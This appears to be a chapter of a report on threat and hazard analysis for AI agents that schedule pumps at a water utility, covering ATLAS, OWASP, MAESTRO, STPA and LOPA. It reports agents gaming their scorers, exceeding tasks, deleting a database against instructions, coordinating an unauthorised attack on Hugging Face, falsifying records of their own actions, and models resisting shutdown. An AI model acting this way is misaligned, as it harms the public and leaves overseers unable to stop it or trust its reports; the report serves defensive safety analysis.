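MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is the equivalent for attacks on AI systems, and version 2026.07 has 16 tactics. It marks which techniques apply to agentic AI and labels them by maturity, for example "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", which helps an analyst with limited time decide what to read first. According to the entry on moving through a network, agents are valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary users. MITRE (2026) has also used ATLAS to map incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and to identify the techniques that many attacks depend on, so blocking one of them interrupts several attacks.

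ATLAS defines every tactic by what an adversary is trying to do. "Persistence", for instance, means that an attacker keeps access across restarts and password changes. At the utility, the vendor's restart service would bring back an agent that the operator had just stopped. This is a serious problem for a shutdown, but a search of ATLAS for persistence would miss it because no adversary is involved.

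The third catalogue comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software weaknesses. In December 2025 it published a top ten for agentic applications, which includes hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents. The list is broader than ATLAS because it includes failures that can cascade without an attacker, and a utility's staff could read it in an afternoon. But an analyst would still have to work out where in a particular system each problem could start.

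### Locating threats with MAESTRO

The MAESTRO threat-modelling framework divides an agent system into seven layers. Zambare and colleagues list them as the foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks (the software that plans and calls tools), deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem of people and other agents.

The layers are most useful for following one threat through a system. The false repair record enters through data operations and changes the plan in the agent framework. Whether anyone notices depends on observability. If the utility's monitoring program also gets its list of available pumps from the maintenance database, it will check the wrong timetable against the same wrong records and report no fault. An analyst who considered each component separately could easily miss this.

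Zambare and colleagues conclude from their two test attacks, the tampered log and a flood of replayed network traffic, that MAESTRO is viable in practice. The evidence is weak because, although both attacks worked, they did not test whether an analyst without MAESTRO would have missed them. The paper also assigns several threats to "memory", "planning" and "reasoning", which are not among the seven layers it lists, so two analysts might well place the same threat differently.

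MAESTRO also has no layer for the physical process, which is a more important gap for infrastructure. "Infrastructure" in its fourth layer means servers and containers. An analyst could complete all seven layers without recording that the utility's storage lasts four hours.

### When the agent causes harm without an attacker

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) argues that older frameworks do not adequately cover collusion between agents, cascading failures or evasion of oversight. None of these needs an outside attacker. The simplest way for an agent to cause harm is to misunderstand what someone wants. Suppose an operator tells the utility's agent to "go easy on station 6 this week" because a bearing is worn. The operator wants the pump to run for fewer hours, but the agent runs it more slowly for longer. Both readings are reasonable, and the log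 will show that the agent followed its instructions. The analyst can look for such cases by collecting the instructions that staff send and asking two people what each instruction means.

*Specification gaming* happens when an agent satisfies the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The agent in the agencies' example does this when it disables security updates to protect uptime. Suppose the score of the utility's agent depends on the chlorine sample that staff take every morning at eight. The agent could raise the dose overnight, pass the test and let the level fall for the rest of the day. Every dose would be within the engineers' limits, so no access control would stop it. The analyst should therefore ask how the agent could improve each number the owner judges it by while the service got worse. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that developers include security constraints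 alongside performance goals and test specifically for gaming.

An agent may also do more than the task requires. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. An employee with no bad intentions could have sent the same request.

At least one agent is confirmed to have damaged a live service using access it legitimately held. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a software company, deleted a customer's production database after the customer had told it to make no more changes. Replit's chief executive publicly acknowledged the deletion. The case involved a business application, not a utility, but it shows that a written instruction to leave a system alone does not limit an agent's access to it.

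Two agents can together cause trouble even if each does its own job properly. The utility's maintenance agent books repairs when the timetable shows a pump standing idle, and the pump-scheduling agent shifts work away from pumps that are due for repair. If a quiet weekend leaves several pumps idle, the maintenance agent may book them all. The scheduling agent then replans around those bookings, which leaves other pumps idle, and the maintenance agent may book those too. By Monday morning the utility could have too few pumps to meet peak demand of 3,200 m³ an hour. The analyst can look for such loops on the data-flow diagram by checking for any path that leaves an agent and returns to it through another.

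### The Hugging Face incident

The largest documented case of unintended coordination among agents took place at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were less likely than usual to refuse cyber tasks, and the test ran without the classifiers that block high-risk activity in the company's products, because the aim was to measure the models' maximum capability. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, without internet access.

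Three investigators sent by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

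Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's first account, in July, said the agents were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Most already had the answers they needed but assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so this large-scale attempt at specification gaming did not raise their scores.

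Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. OpenAI reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models before the incident, and that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods the longer they worked. They also adopted one another's goals. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but joined it anyway.

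The incident also shows how a partial clean-up can fail. On 4 July, before the attack, heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal software repository. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the repository, which happened to erase an earlier message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July agents had set up a new board. A team at OpenAI had seen message-board activity in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know that the board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several missed warnings.

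How much of this applies to a utility is debatable. OpenAI had asked these agents to break into software, with safeguards reduced, and no water company would do either. OpenAI says that the guardrails in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe. The outside investigators could not confirm this, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, lists the effectiveness of safeguards among the questions outside its scope. Greenblatt also estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. The numbers of agents and messages are more certain than the account of the agents' motives, because the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable".

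Still, two of the conditions could easily occur at a water company. One is an impossible task. If the utility tells its agent to keep every reservoir above a set level during a major pump failure, the agent needs an acceptable way to report that it can't. The other is a database or folder of notes that several agents can read and write. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* concludes that testing agents one at a time can miss what they can do together. For the utility, that means testing the scheduling agent, its sub-agents and the maintenance agent as a group.

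### Whether an agent might resist a stop

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews tests by several research groups in which some models interfered with attempts to shut them down or replace them. The proposed explanation is that, even without any wish to survive, an agent trained to overcome obstacles may treat a shutdown as another obstacle, because it cannot finish its task once it is switched off.

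Critics usually object that these tests are contrived, because the researchers removed the acceptable options or gave the model a goal that conflicted with the shutdown, and then reported that it behaved badly. Chin accepts that all the tests were adversarial by design and notes that Anthropic, which ran one of them, had not seen the behaviour in real deployments. He replies that engineers test safety-critical systems under the conditions most likely to make them fail, and that separate groups found similar behaviour in models from different companies.

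The reply is a convincing reason to list resistance as a threat, but it provides little evidence of how often resistance would occur. Rates differed widely between models, and explicit instructions to allow a shutdown reduced resistance but did not always end it. The conflict that the tests created could also arise fairly easily in real infrastructure, for example from a stop order during a water shortage.

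The Hugging Face incident adds some indirect evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents tried to falsify records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in roughly 7 per cent of the evaluated transcripts. The agents mainly targeted the scorer, and Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But operators rely partly on an agent's records to decide whether to stop it, and a false record misleads them just as much if the agent wrote it for a different reader.

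### The utility's threat list

A threat list for this purpose needs a column that most security templates lack, for what would remain after someone stopped the agent.

| Threat | Needs an attacker? | What a stop would leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| False repair records produce a timetable that delivers too little water | No, a typing error is enough | Wrong times at the stations and a false note in memory |
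| An intruder sends pump times with the agent's credential | Yes | The intruder's access, until the utility cancels the credential |
| The agent raises the chlorine dose only before the morning sample | No | The latest dose, whether high or low |
| The scheduling and maintenance agents take too many pumps out of service | No | Pumps under repair, and a maintenance agent that is still booking more |
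| A wrong stock figure leads to repeated chemical orders | No | Orders that only the supplier can withdraw |
| The agent delays or works around a stop order | No | Any jobs or sub-agents it started in the meantime |

Only one of the six threats requires an attacker, so a utility that relied only on ATT&CK and ATLAS would have a much shorter list. In every row, someone still has work to do after the agent stops.

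## Finding harmful commands and harmful stops

Five of the six threats on the utility's list need no attacker, and some need no fault either. For example, the scheduling and maintenance agents can take too many pumps out of service while each does exactly what its owner asked. Engineers knew of such accidents long before AI agents existed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft touched the ground. Sensors in the legs signalled the landing, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal for the sensors, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

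Their other examples include the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. On a moving ferry, the devices worked as specified and disabled all the parked rental cars, and the ferry system stopped running until enough tow trucks arrived. In both cases, the harm came from something switching off at the wrong moment, which can also happen when an operator stops an agent.

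*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a hazard analysis method designed for such accidents. Leveson and Thomas treat safety as a control problem, and preventing breakdowns is only one part of it. The analyst lists the commands that people and machines can give, then looks for when each one would cause harm. The four steps are to name the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, and find their causes.

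### Losses and hazards

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the utility, the main ones are that customers fall ill or go without water, that a worker gets hurt, and that pumps or pipes break. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The utility cannot prevent a heatwave, but it can avoid starting one with empty reservoirs. It might list four hazards:

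- H1: Storage is too low to keep the mains under pressure.
- H2: Water leaves the treatment works with too much or too little chlorine.
- H3: Pressure in the mains exceeds what the pipes can take.
- H4: Equipment can start while someone is working on it.

Leveson and Thomas advise limiting the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out individual components. "Pump 2 fails" would be a poor entry because it is only one possible cause of H1, and an analyst who started there would tend to look for more breakdowns. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the list is meant to define what unsafe means.

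The analyst inverts each hazard to get a constraint. For H1, the constraint is that storage must stay high enough to keep the mains under pressure. The analyst also adds a constraint in case the hazard occurs anyway, which is that someone must notice the low storage and restore supply before customers lose water.

### The control structure

The next step is a diagram of who controls what. Controllers, which may be people, organisations or programs, stand above whatever they control. Downward arrows represent commands and upward arrows represent feedback. Each controller has a *process model*, its picture of the state of what it controls, and many accidents begin when that picture is wrong. Unlike a data-flow diagram, this control structure shows who has authority and omits how the components are connected.

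In the utility's simplest version, the shift operator supervises the agent, the agent directs the controllers at the 14 stations, and those controllers run the pumps. The operator can correct or stop the agent. The agent sends start and stop times to the controllers and receives reservoir levels and repair records in return. The vendor's restart service is on the same level as the operator because it can also control whether the agent runs.

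Leveson and Thomas note that the drawing alone can expose flaws. Two controllers may be able to give conflicting commands with no way to resolve the conflict, or a controller may lack the feedback it needs to choose a safe command. The restart service has both flaws. It can undo the operator's stop, and it cannot distinguish a deliberate stop from a crash. Sending the service a separate "stop in force" signal would correct this, and the utility could ask the vendor for it before any further analysis.

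An arrow from the operator to the agent means only that the operator can send a command, not that the agent will obey it. The analyst can therefore include an agent that resists a stop without changing the method.

### Four ways a command can cause harm

An *unsafe control action* is a command that will lead to a hazard in particular circumstances. STPA has four categories of these, which the handbook describes as provably complete:

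1. Nobody gives the command when the system needs it.
2. Someone gives it when they should not, or gives too much or too little of it.
3. Someone gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. Its effect ends too soon or lasts too long.

The circumstances of a command matter because no engineer would build in a command that was always harmful. Starting a pump is routine unless a repair crew has the pump open. The analyst should record the actual circumstances, not what the controller believes about them. "The agent starts a pump that it wrongly believes is free" combines a harmful command with its cause, which the analyst identifies in a later step.

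The table applies the four categories to two of the utility's commands.

| How the command causes harm | "Start pump", from the agent to a station | "Stop the agent", from the operator to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not start a pump while storage is falling and demand is rising (H1) | The operator does not stop the agent while its timetable is emptying the storage (H1) |
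| Given when it should not be | The agent starts a pump while a crew has it open for repair (H4) | The operator stops the agent while it is working normally and nobody is ready to schedule the pumps (H1) |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent starts several pumps at the same moment and sends a pressure surge through the mains (H3) | The operator stops the agent before the vendor has disabled the restart service, and a new copy resumes the faulty timetable (H1) or dose (H2) |
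| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent ends a pump's run before the reservoir has refilled for the morning peak (H1), or keeps it running when pressure is already high (H3) | The operator lets the agent resume before anyone has corrected its notes, or keeps it off after the loaded timetable has run out and nobody has written another (H1) |

In the right-hand column, shutdown is a command with its own hazards. Leveson and Thomas analyse an aircraft crew's command to switch off an automatic brake controller in the same way. Leaving the controller on is dangerous when the brakes behave abnormally, but switching it off is dangerous when the brakes are working and the aircraft needs the anti-skid function, or when automatic braking has not finished.

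They leave the duration column empty for that command, because switching off is a single event. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, fills it in for an AI deployment, where the team may keep the system shut down for too long after investigating and dealing with the problem. Mylius's version suits the utility better because a restart service is waiting to bring the agent back. Someone therefore has to maintain the stop, which can end too soon as well as last too long.

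The entries in the right-hand column conflict. Suppose the false repair records from the earlier attack tree have cut delivery to 1,500 m³ an hour, and the operator notices after 12 hours. At average demand, storage that was full at the start would be down to 2,000 m³. If the pumps keep following the faulty timetable, that water lasts four more hours. If the operator stops the agent and clears the timetable without replacing it, no pump runs and the water lasts one hour. Stopping the agent promptly would therefore make the water run out sooner, although waiting would not prevent the shortage.

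The handbook describes STPA as a worst-case method, in which the analyst records a harmful command even if a safeguard is supposed to block it. At the utility, an engineer might leave out "the agent sets too high a dose" because the dosing controller has a maximum. Keeping the entry gives someone a reason to check who can change that maximum, which could lead them to the leftover commissioning permission.

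### Finding the causes

An analyst then works backwards from each harmful command to explain how it could happen, and also looks for ways in which a correct command could fail to take effect. Beginners often get stuck at this point. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal procedure that guides them and makes gaps easier to spot. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, summarise it as four questions. Applied to the operator's stop order, they might lead to these answers:

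- How could the operator make the wrong decision with correct feedback? The screen shows storage falling, but the operator has never scheduled 14 stations by hand and hopes that the agent will recover.
- How could wrong or late feedback lead to the wrong decision? The monitoring program reads the same false repair records as the agent and reports no fault.
- How could a correct order fail to get through? The main program stops, but sub-agents on the vendor's cloud carry on.
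- How could the order get through without the expected result? The agent stops, but the stations keep following the times it has already loaded.

The remedies for these problems are practice for the operator, a source of pump data other than the maintenance database, a stop that covers sub-agents, and a way to replace the loaded times. A faster stop button would not help with any of the problems.

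The causes of an unnecessary stop need the same attention. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms from AI systems can cause needless downtime and distract operators, which may lead to further mistakes. If the utility added an alarm after every missed stop, it might get more unnecessary stops.

To include attackers, the analyst asks at each point how someone could forge, alter or block the command or the feedback. The false repair record therefore appears again, as one reason the monitoring program might report no fault. STPA shows the analyst where false data would matter, but the analyst still needs the catalogues of attacks to learn how intruders usually plant it.

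### What studies of AI agents have found

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to language-model agents, mostly inside AI companies. Mylius analysed an agent that helps with research at an AI company and might leak the company's code. In one scenario, the responsible team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because of pressure to finish important research, and the security staff lack the authority to force it. At a utility, the pressure would be to keep the water running, which is a better reason to delay and so probably harder to overrule.

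The study is a demonstration that focuses on one of six losses and traces four harmful commands to their causes. Mylius does not claim that other systematic methods would have missed these causes.

Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent at a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One of the eight hazards they identify is that the deployment creates dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or shutdown. They derive three constraints from it. The company must not create such dependencies. If they arise anyway, it must restore the ability to shut down before the agent continues with safety-relevant work. If losses have already occurred, it must stop the agent by other means, such as cutting its network connection or revoking its credentials.

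The last constraint would need more work before a utility could use it. Revoking the agent's credential would also cut off the sub-agents that forecast demand, so this emergency method could itself lead to H1. Each alternative way of stopping the agent needs its own column in the table.

Carlucci and colleagues also found that a stop could come too late even if everyone did their job, because approval is slow or the warning waits in a queue. They draw on public accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI that describe reviewing agents' sessions after they end. Such reviews may help prevent later incidents, but they happen too late to prompt anyone to stop one in progress.

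They found STPA less useful for gradual decline, so for that they used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident. They describe permission exceptions that accumulate, staff who remove alerts that have never caught anything, and reviewers whose workload grows while the rules stay the same. Each change is reasonable, but they all reduce the margin of safety at once. An STPA study done only before the agent goes live would probably miss this, so the utility would have to compare the study with actual practice periodically. The second method is also limited because it assumes that nobody is deliberately working around the controls.

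Neither study tested its results against a real deployment. Carlucci and colleagues call their findings candidates and don't rank them, because ranking would require data that only the companies have. They say that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They also treat loss of human control over critical infrastructure as a loss to society, outside the boundary of the company they model. A utility can reuse the procedure from either study but needs its own list of hazards, because a needless shutdown at a software company mostly wastes working time, and none of the eight hazards involves a town losing its water supply.

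Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to suggest causes, and a utility short of staff might do the same. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a safety-analysis tool built on a language model. It identifies hazards including unlogged model calls, rules that changed between runs, and a tampered system description that steered the analysis. The utility's engineers should at least keep the log and check the entries themselves. The pump-scheduling agent should not do the analysis, because it would then help decide which of its own actions count as dangerous.

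### Choosing between STPA and other methods

Sources disagree about how much work STPA takes. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But they are promoting their own method, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* calls it labour-intensive. The most concrete figure comes from a Google pilot described by Mylius, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and identified defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Thomas also co-wrote Google's report, so it is not independent evidence, but it suggests that a utility should plan for months of part-time work, or less if it starts with a single loss.

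Three other methods start from different places and may suit parts of the utility better.

| Method | Starts from | Effort | Prefer it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Losses, then the commands that could cause them | Months of part-time work for a small team | Agents, software and people that give commands |
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | A deviation from the intended behaviour of one part of a process | A series of meetings between specialists; more parts mean more meetings | Pipes, tanks and dosing lines with a settled design |
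| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | The ways in which a single component can fail | Grows with the number of components | Valves, switches and other equipment that the fallback needs |
| Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE) | The worst outcomes that a skilled intruder could cause | Large, and repeated over time | A few catastrophic outcomes that could justify changing the equipment |

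**HAZOP.** *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) defines a HAZOP as a structured examination of a process to find problems that could endanger people or equipment or hinder efficient operation. The team takes one part of the plant at a time and combines what should happen there with words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For "more" on the utility's chlorine line, the team asks what could raise the flow and how that would affect the water.

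Carlucci and colleagues decided against HAZOP for their coding agent because the method assumes well-defined parts with a clear intended behaviour. An agent's plan has no correct value at each stage to compare it with. The chlorine line does have correct values, and too much chlorine has the same effect whoever set the dose. A HAZOP of the physical plant can therefore identify the consequences to use in an STPA of the agent.

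In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst works from the bottom up, predicting the effects of each way each component could fail. This suits the hand controls at the utility's stations, three of which nobody has tested since the agent took over. A switch might stick, or an indicator might show a pump running when it is not. FMEA is less useful for the agent, because "produces a wrong timetable" would be a single entry with little detail about when or why it happens.

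Analysts who consider components one by one also tend to miss the connections between them. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft had fans and valves to clear smoke if a battery malfunctioned. But the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them, so the valves could not move. A utility could make the same mistake with a fallback that depends on the agent's own network connection.

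Idaho National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, developed **CCE** for critical infrastructure. The method assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. Industrial Cyber's *CIE and CCE methodologies can deliver engineered industrial systems* lists its four phases as consequence prioritisation, system-of-systems analysis, consequence-based targeting, and mitigations and protection. The team picks the worst events, finds the devices that make them possible, works out how an attacker could reach those devices, and then changes the design.

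The laboratory wants these changes to include engineering solutions as well as cyber security controls. At the utility, a float switch could start a pump whenever a reservoir fell below a set level, whatever commands the station received over the network. The switch would work equally well against an intruder, a typing error and an agent's mistake. The assumption that the attacker is already inside also fits an agent, because an agent starts out with valid credentials.

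CCE concentrates on sabotage, so a team could complete all four phases without asking what happens when the utility itself stops the agent. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Phase 1 4 Reference Document* (2023) also calls CCE "a considerable undertaking", and the laboratory conducts its top-tier engagements with organisations whose services are highly critical to national security. A utility of this size would probably do better to start with STPA, then apply the central idea of CCE to its one or two worst outcomes.

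### Can anyone list the actions of an open-ended agent?

An obvious objection to using STPA on a language-model agent is that any list of the agent's harmful actions will be incomplete. Unlike an aircraft brake controller, which has a handful of commands, an agent can invent plans that nobody foresaw.

An analyst can't list every plan the agent might make, but may still be able to list the effects those plans could have on the plant. The utility's agent can directly affect the pumps only through the start and stop times it sends to 14 stations. Stored water would run out soonest if no pump ran, and the analyst can work out how long it would last without predicting the agent's plans. Leveson and Thomas take a similar approach to human controllers, whose thoughts nobody can list either.

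The exercise also shows where limits are missing. For example, nobody can state the most the agent could spend on chemicals until someone sets a monthly limit.

Harmful combinations of commands are harder to find. Taking a pump out of service may be harmless unless four others are already out. In the handbook, the circumstances of a command can include earlier commands, so the analyst can cover this case if they think of it. A limit on the total effect is more dependable. For example, a separate program could reject any repair booking that would leave the utility unable to pump 3,200 m³ an hour, its peak demand. This would work even for combinations that nobody had listed, including the loop between the scheduling and maintenance agents.

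The agent can also act through people. In one of Mylius's scenarios, an agent persuades a human auditor to approve a suspicious result. If the utility's agent can ask a field crew to close a valve, that request belongs on the list of commands even though the agent has no access to the valve.

The objection is strongest when the agent can write and run its own programs on the control network. Its possible commands are then too many to list, and the worst case is whatever the pumps, valves and dosing equipment can physically do. Only limits built into the equipment, or into controllers the agent cannot change, would still restrict it. The utility's agent doesn't need permission to run its own programs to schedule pumps, and the analysis remains manageable without that permission.

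## Estimating how likely and how bad each failure is

The utility now has a list of threats and a table of harmful commands, but it cannot deal with all of them at once. To decide what to fix first, it needs to estimate how often each failure would happen and how much harm it would do. Harm is often easier to estimate, because engineers can calculate how long stored water lasts. Likelihood is harder, because nobody has publicly documented an agent like this one, so there are no published failure counts to work from.

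### Multiplying ranks

The quickest method is to rank each threat on a few short scales and multiply the ranks. Zambare and colleagues did this for the network-monitoring agent on which they tried MAESTRO. They rated likelihood (P), impact (I) and exploitability (E) as low, medium or high, turned those words into 1, 2 and 3, and calculated a risk score:

R = P × I × E

Tampering with the agent's memory scored 2 × 3 × 2 = 12.

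A team could score the utility's six threats this way in an afternoon, and arguing about the ranks would probably teach them something. But the product of the ranks means little, because ranks only give an order. "High" is more than "medium", but nobody has established that it is one and a half times as much. One of the paper's example threats has high likelihood, high impact and low exploitability. It scores 9, so it comes before a threat that is medium on all three scales, which scores 8. If low, medium and high stood for 1, 3 and 4 instead, they would keep their order, but the scores would be 16 and 27, and the second threat would come first.

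Failures with equal scores can also pose very unequal risks. Suppose one failure happens ten times a year and costs €1,000 each time, while another happens once in 50 years and costs €50 million. If the team multiplies only the likelihood and impact ratings, both failures score 3, but the first costs an average of €10,000 a year and the second €1 million.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found similar faults in risk matrices, the grids that combine a frequency rating with a severity rating. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random if frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is common in infrastructure. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people recommend matrices especially when they have little data,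 as is the case for anyone assessing an agent.

The exploitability scale measures how easily an adversary could carry out a threat, but five of the utility's six threats need no adversary. When there is one, an easy attack is already a reason to rate the likelihood as high, so scoring exploitability separately counts the same fact twice. The ratings are still good enough for a first sort of the threats if the team keeps them as words and doesn't multiply them.

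### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers in the process industries often use *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA), which works with frequencies and probabilities instead of ranks. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, a talk by a specialist at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes it as a way to assess the balance between a process's risk and the measures that reduce it. It has four steps:

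1. Choose one harmful event and one cause, and estimate how many times a year the cause occurs.
2. List the protection layers that could stop the cause from leading to the event, and estimate how often each one fails when needed.
3. Multiply these numbers to get the yearly frequency of the event.
4. Compare the result with the highest frequency that the owner will tolerate.

If several causes can lead to the same event, the analyst can repeat the calculation for each cause and then add up the results, as Chambers (2020) explains in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*.

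We assume that the utility's agent gives 0.5 harmful commands a year. Three layers could prevent the harm: limits in the station controllers, an operator who responds to alarms, and manual takeover of the pumps. Each fails one time in ten. If the layers fail independently, the utility can expect 0.0005 harmful events a year.

Now suppose that the agent can change the limits, as it can in the dosing controller until someone revokes the leftover commissioning permission. Suppose also that the utility lets the agent filter alarms so that the night operator gets fewer false ones. An agent that has misjudged the situation badly enough to give a harmful command may well dismiss the resulting alarm as false. Neither the limits nor the alarm is then independent of the agent that caused the failure, so neither counts as a protection layer.

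| Layers that count | Calculation | Harmful events a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits, alarm response and takeover | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Takeover only | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 years |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 years |

Both rows describe the same equipment, but the risk in the second is a hundred times higher. If the utility tolerates one such event in 1,000 years, the second row's risk is 50 times too high. The utility could buy another safeguard that fails at most once in every 50 times it is needed, but it would be much cheaper to remove the agent's permission to edit the limits and send the alarms straight to the operator.

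Giving the two layers no credit is probably too pessimistic, because the agent is unlikely to defeat them every time. But even if it defeats both layers for only one harmful command in ten, and they fail independently the rest of the time, the result is 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) × 0.1 = 0.00545 events a year, which is still about 11 times the original estimate.

Engineers make the same mistake in systems without AI. After a petrol tank overfilled and the vapour exploded at Buncefield, England, in December 2005, British regulators asked fuel storage sites for layer of protection analysis (LOPA) studies. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes errors in those studies. In one, a second operator checked the first operator's reading of the tank level. The analysts assumed that each would make a mistake once in 1,000 times, and multiplied the two figures to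 get one in a million. But people who work together can make related mistakes, and official guidance warned that the second check might not reduce the error at all. Other studies counted an alarm as protection even though the event began with a failure of the system that raised the alarm.

Chambers and Pearson also criticise studies that counted a detector and an alarm as a layer of protection without saying how anyone would respond. To take over manually, the utility's night operator would have to notice the problem, decide to act and run 14 stations by hand before the water runs out. The operator has never done this, so a failure rate of one in ten looks optimistic. Chambers and Pearson recommend conservative values where evidence is missing. The most conservative is to assume that takeover always fails, which puts the utility in the table's last row.

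For equipment, the chance of failure also depends on how often someone tests it. Chambers gives an approximation for the average probability that a device fails when needed:

PFD = λ × T / 2

Here λ is the number of dangerous hidden faults per year and T is the number of years between tests. A hand switch that develops such a fault once in ten years on average would fail 5 per cent of the time if tested yearly, and about 10 per cent if tested every two years. Nobody has tested the hand controls at three of the utility's stations since the agent took over a year ago, so the chance of a hidden fault there is still rising.

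Attackers can also remove the independence that LOPA assumes. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) points out that one intruder might reach both a plant's control and safety systems, so an analyst can no longer treat them as independent when cyber attack is a possible cause. An agent with credentials for both systems creates the same problem. Chambers considers LOPA poorly suited to complex systems because failures that depend on one another violate its assumptions. He also warns that putting numbers on human reliability can distract engineers from finding barriers against human error. The utility may find it more useful to learn what each layer depends on than to have the final figure.

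### A model of failure paths and residual risk

LOPA shows how many barriers stand between a cause and its harm, but reveals little about the path the failure takes. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a method that models both this path and the risk that remains after safeguards.

They draw the system as a graph with seven layers: physical state, sensors, data, computing, actuators, environment and time. A layer can fail in five ways: corruption, delay, omission, replay and "coupling abuse", which means misuse of the connections between parts. A failure path is a sequence of these failures. For the utility's false repair record, the path might run from corrupted data to a corrupted plan to pumps that start too late.

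Each path gets a risk score:

R = (F × Rᵢ × E × S × A) / K

F is the frequency of the threat, Rᵢ is the extent to which it can reach the system, E is how easily someone could exploit the weakness, S is the severity of the final consequence and A is how much the harm spreads along the way. K measures how well the controls work. Karim and colleagues calculate K with a Markov model, in which the system moves at random between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered and catastrophic, and the chance of each move depends only on the current state. K is the probability of reaching the catastrophic state within a chosen time under baseline controls, divided by the same probability under the controls being assessed.

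If K is 2, the controls halve the probability of catastrophe. If K is below 1, they increase it, which can happen when the control is a stop. In the earlier example of the faulty timetable, stopping the agent and clearing the timetable cut the remaining supply from four hours to one. Over the next two hours, K would be far below 1, because the stop would cause a shortage that would not otherwise happen by then. Neither MAESTRO scores nor the basic LOPA calculation would show this.

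Karim and colleagues tried the method on two illustrative cases, a warehouse robot and a bank agent that processes loan documents. They used a time horizon of 0.75 seconds for both.

| Result | Warehouse robot | Bank agent |
|---|---|---|
| Control effectiveness, K | 1.527 | 1.339 |
| Probability of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds | 0.506 | 0.223 |
| Residual risk score | 2,563,283 | 966,412 |
| Score that 5 per cent of 5,000 simulated runs exceeded | 6,766,279 | 2,348,066 |

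With these values of K, the controls cut the probability of catastrophe from about 0.77 to 0.51 for the robot and from about 0.30 to 0.22 for the bank agent. The scores have no unit such as euros or injuries, and Karim and colleagues say they are only for comparison. Even the comparison mostly reflects the assumed severity and spread. The product of these two inputs is 2.64 times as high for the robot as for the bank agent, and the robot's final score is 2.65 times as high. Experts chose the inputs, so seven-digit scores suggest far more precision than the method has.

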